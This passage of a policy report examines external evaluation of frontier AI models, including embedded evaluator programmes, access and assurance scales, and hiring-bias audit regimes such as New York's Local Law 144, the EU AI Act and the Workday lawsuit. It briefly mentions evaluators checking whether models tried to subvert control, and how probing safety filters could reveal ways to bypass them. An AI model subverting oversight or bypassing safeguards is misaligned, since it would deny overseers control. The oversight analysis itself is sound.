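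Apollo Research faces a different restriction, which covers what OpenAI employees tell it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs, before reporting it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

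OpenAI also has some control over when findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix a fault before publication. If the fault were bias in a hiring model, employers would go on using the model during that time without knowing it was biased.

### The dispute over OpenAI's access

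Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter someone with a complaint about the company.

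OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can use a set procedure to get official statements about things they have learned informally. Standards are indeed lacking, as Anthropic also acknowledges, but that doesn't explain why the programme differs from Altman's promise, since OpenAI could have given evaluators the access its own employees have without waiting for a standard. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but also considers Altman's promise unfulfilled.

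In early December, Apollo complained that its assignment had narrowed further. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's description a mischaracterisation. Both articles come from small outlets and give few details of OpenAI's side.

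The November announcements partly support Apollo's complaint. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work on training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI's description of the first stage promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints, in the plural, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. "Selected" let OpenAI choose what to share, but one part of one model's training would be a very small selection. Apollo might still be able to judge whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but it could say much less about whether models had tried to subvert control while OpenAI's staff were using them.

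### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting company. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

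Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluators, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. It also holds that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough that one client may not matter much to its survival, but the client still chooses the evaluator and can choose another next time. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in their trusting the technology.

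### Whether embedded evaluators look for bias

The announced assessments cover dangerous capabilities, misalignment, the safeguards against them and the speed of AI research. None of them tests for discrimination. Transluce's review of tests for manipulation comes closest to everyday harm, because a manipulative chatbot could mislead its users. Transluce also studies child safety, but not as part of this pilot. Accenture's assignment is to test models and safeguards in general, which is broad enough to include bias, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention bias.

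METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The same access would be very useful to a bias auditor, who could see whether a callback gap changed during that stage of training.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that a developer first state a claim about safety, which the evaluators then try to verify or disprove. This method could also work for bias. A company could claim, for example, that its model's callback gap is below half a percentage point across a stated set of jobs. But companies have little reason to volunteer a claim about hiring if their terms forbid using the model for it.

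### Three levels of access

A company can describe very different arrangements as "external testing". In January 2026 two groups of researchers proposed scales to make such descriptions more precise. One scale measures what the evaluator can access, and the other measures how much readers can trust the conclusions.

The access levels come from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, because evaluators can have plenty of one and little of another. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

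| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

A typical academic API study falls just below AL1. The researcher has black-box access, but only to the commercial model after release. Charnock and colleagues classify that as no external access before deployment, because filters may hide what the model can do and rate limits may prevent a large enough sample. These problems are serious when testing whether a model could help build a weapon, but matter less in a bias audit, where the released model is often the right thing to test. Academics also have far more than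 a week to test the model, unless the company retires it.

Studies of open-weight models don't fit any level. Karvonen and Marks had white-box access to Gemma, as in AL3, but only public information about how Google trained it, which is closer to AL1.

### The security case against wider access

Deeper access creates risks that a company can't dismiss. Charnock and colleagues note that log probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who examine a model's safety filters may learn how to bypass them, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

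Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. An evaluator might use a temporary account that logs every action, and might read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. But these precautions take up staff time, and a company can't supervise thousands of academics as closely as six people in its own office. Security is therefore a good reason to keep the deepest access to a small group, but a weaker reason to restrict simple tests for bias.

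### Four levels of assurance

The second scale comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Their AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, express how much confidence such an audit justifies:

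- AAL-1 is the best current practice as of January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

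Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't consider the two highest levels feasible yet. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would carry out these audits.

Even a careful API study falls outside this scale, because it uses only public information and doesn't examine the company. Transluce's six-week review of selected tests is probably closest to AAL-1. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic may come closer to AAL-2, because the evaluators can observe the company directly and don't have to rely on prepared documents.

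A low assurance level doesn't make a finding false. If a paired audit through the official API finds a large callback gap, the developer can't refute it by pointing out that the auditor never visited its offices. The assurance level matters more when an audit finds nothing wrong, because that result is reassuring only if the auditor examined the right systems. Academic auditors also have an advantage over embedded evaluators because the company has no right to redact their papers.

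Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. False medical information would count as unintended behaviour, and discrimination could too, though it isn't one of their main examples. They also propose that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a model changes, whereas New York's law on hiring software uses a fixed period.

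### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the tool.

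The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In Gao, Jiang and Yan's audit, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 92% of White-coded candidates and 90% of Black-coded ones, an impact ratio of 0.98. The human employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment gave White-coded candidates 50% more callbacks, a ratio of 0.67. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

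An impact ratio compares the rates at which a tool selects applicants from different groups. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 White applicants and 90 of 400 Black applicants, the rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the ratio is 0.75. The tool might be responding to names, or it might reward a qualification that fewer of the Black applicants have. A paired audit, which measures a callback gap, can isolate the effect of a name, but it can't show how the tool's other criteria affect the people who actually apply. A regulator would need both measures to tell whether a low ratio comes from unequal treatment of similar people or from the criteria themselves.

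The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor, but one of them still hires and pays the auditor. The auditor normally works from records of past applicants and the tool's decisions about them, which academics rarely get. The law doesn't require access to the underlying model, so if a vendor builds its tool on a GPT model, OpenAI needn't take part. The auditor may then find that the tool is biased without learning whether the model or the vendor's instructions caused the bias.

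The law is also narrow. Its audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, but not age or disability. A tool falls under the city's rules only if its output replaces human judgment, overrules it or counts for more than any other criterion. An employer that gives a model's score the same weight as an interview could reasonably conclude that it needs no audit. Because the law requires an audit only once a year, a vendor could switch to a model with a larger callback gap a month after the audit.

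### Hiring systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. Under the original text, the duties for such systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring software.

Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the hiring system, or has someone develop it, and sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and check its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. If the provider doesn't train a model, the rules on data cover only the data it uses for testing. This would probably apply to a vendor that only writes prompts for someone else's model, so nobody would have to examine the model's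 training data for bias in hiring.

The Act doesn't normally require an outside audit of hiring software. The provider assesses its own system, declares that it complies and bears the cost. Public authorities can inspect the documentation and data, and in some cases the source code, but academics have no such right. Employers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell candidates about its use.

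The developer of the underlying model must give vendors documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, but doesn't have to share its weights or training data. An employer can also acquire a provider's duties by using a general-purpose system for hiring when its maker didn't intend that use. A firm that sorts applicants with ChatGPT, against OpenAI's terms, may therefore be responsible for checks it has no practical way to do.

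### The Workday case

In the United States, a lawsuit may reveal more about a vendor's software than a required audit. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its hiring platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

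Workday argued that it was not liable under employment discrimination law because it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed part of the hiring decision to its software. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

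If a court ultimately accepts the agent theory, vendors will have a strong financial reason to test their tools for every kind of discrimination the law covers. A New York audit would not have tested for the age bias Mobley alleges.

Outsiders can also obtain evidence through a lawsuit, without the company's permission. The parties can demand documents and data relevant to their claims, and the plaintiffs' experts may be able to study how the software treated real applicants. But this takes years and a lot of money, and courts can keep trade secrets out of public view. An academic who is not serving as an expert in the case may learn nothing until trial, and a settlement could keep the evidence private permanently.

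### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU asks for outside testing for the most severe risks from AI models. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models. Companies that sign this chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test those models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

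Signatories must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define what is appropriate in practice. It refers to three standards: best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If their reading is right, a company could meet the lowest standard by giving evaluators only black-box access and minimal information.

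The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so a company could ask external evaluators to test for discrimination. But a bias that affects applicants to one firm would probably be too small to count as systemic, even if the same model screened candidates for hundreds of other firms. The table compares the Code with the three routes that deal with bias in hiring.

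| Route | Who is examined | Who examines and who pays | Access to the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer's tool, often a vendor's product | An independent auditor, paid by the employer or vendor | Not required |
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | The provider of the hiring system | The provider itself, at its own cost | Documentation for the provider; wider powers for public authorities |
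| Workday lawsuit | The vendor | The plaintiffs' experts and the court, with each side normally paying its own experts | Possible if relevant to the claims and the court allows it |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer of the model | External evaluators, with access and resources from the developer | Yes, at a level the Code calls "appropriate" |
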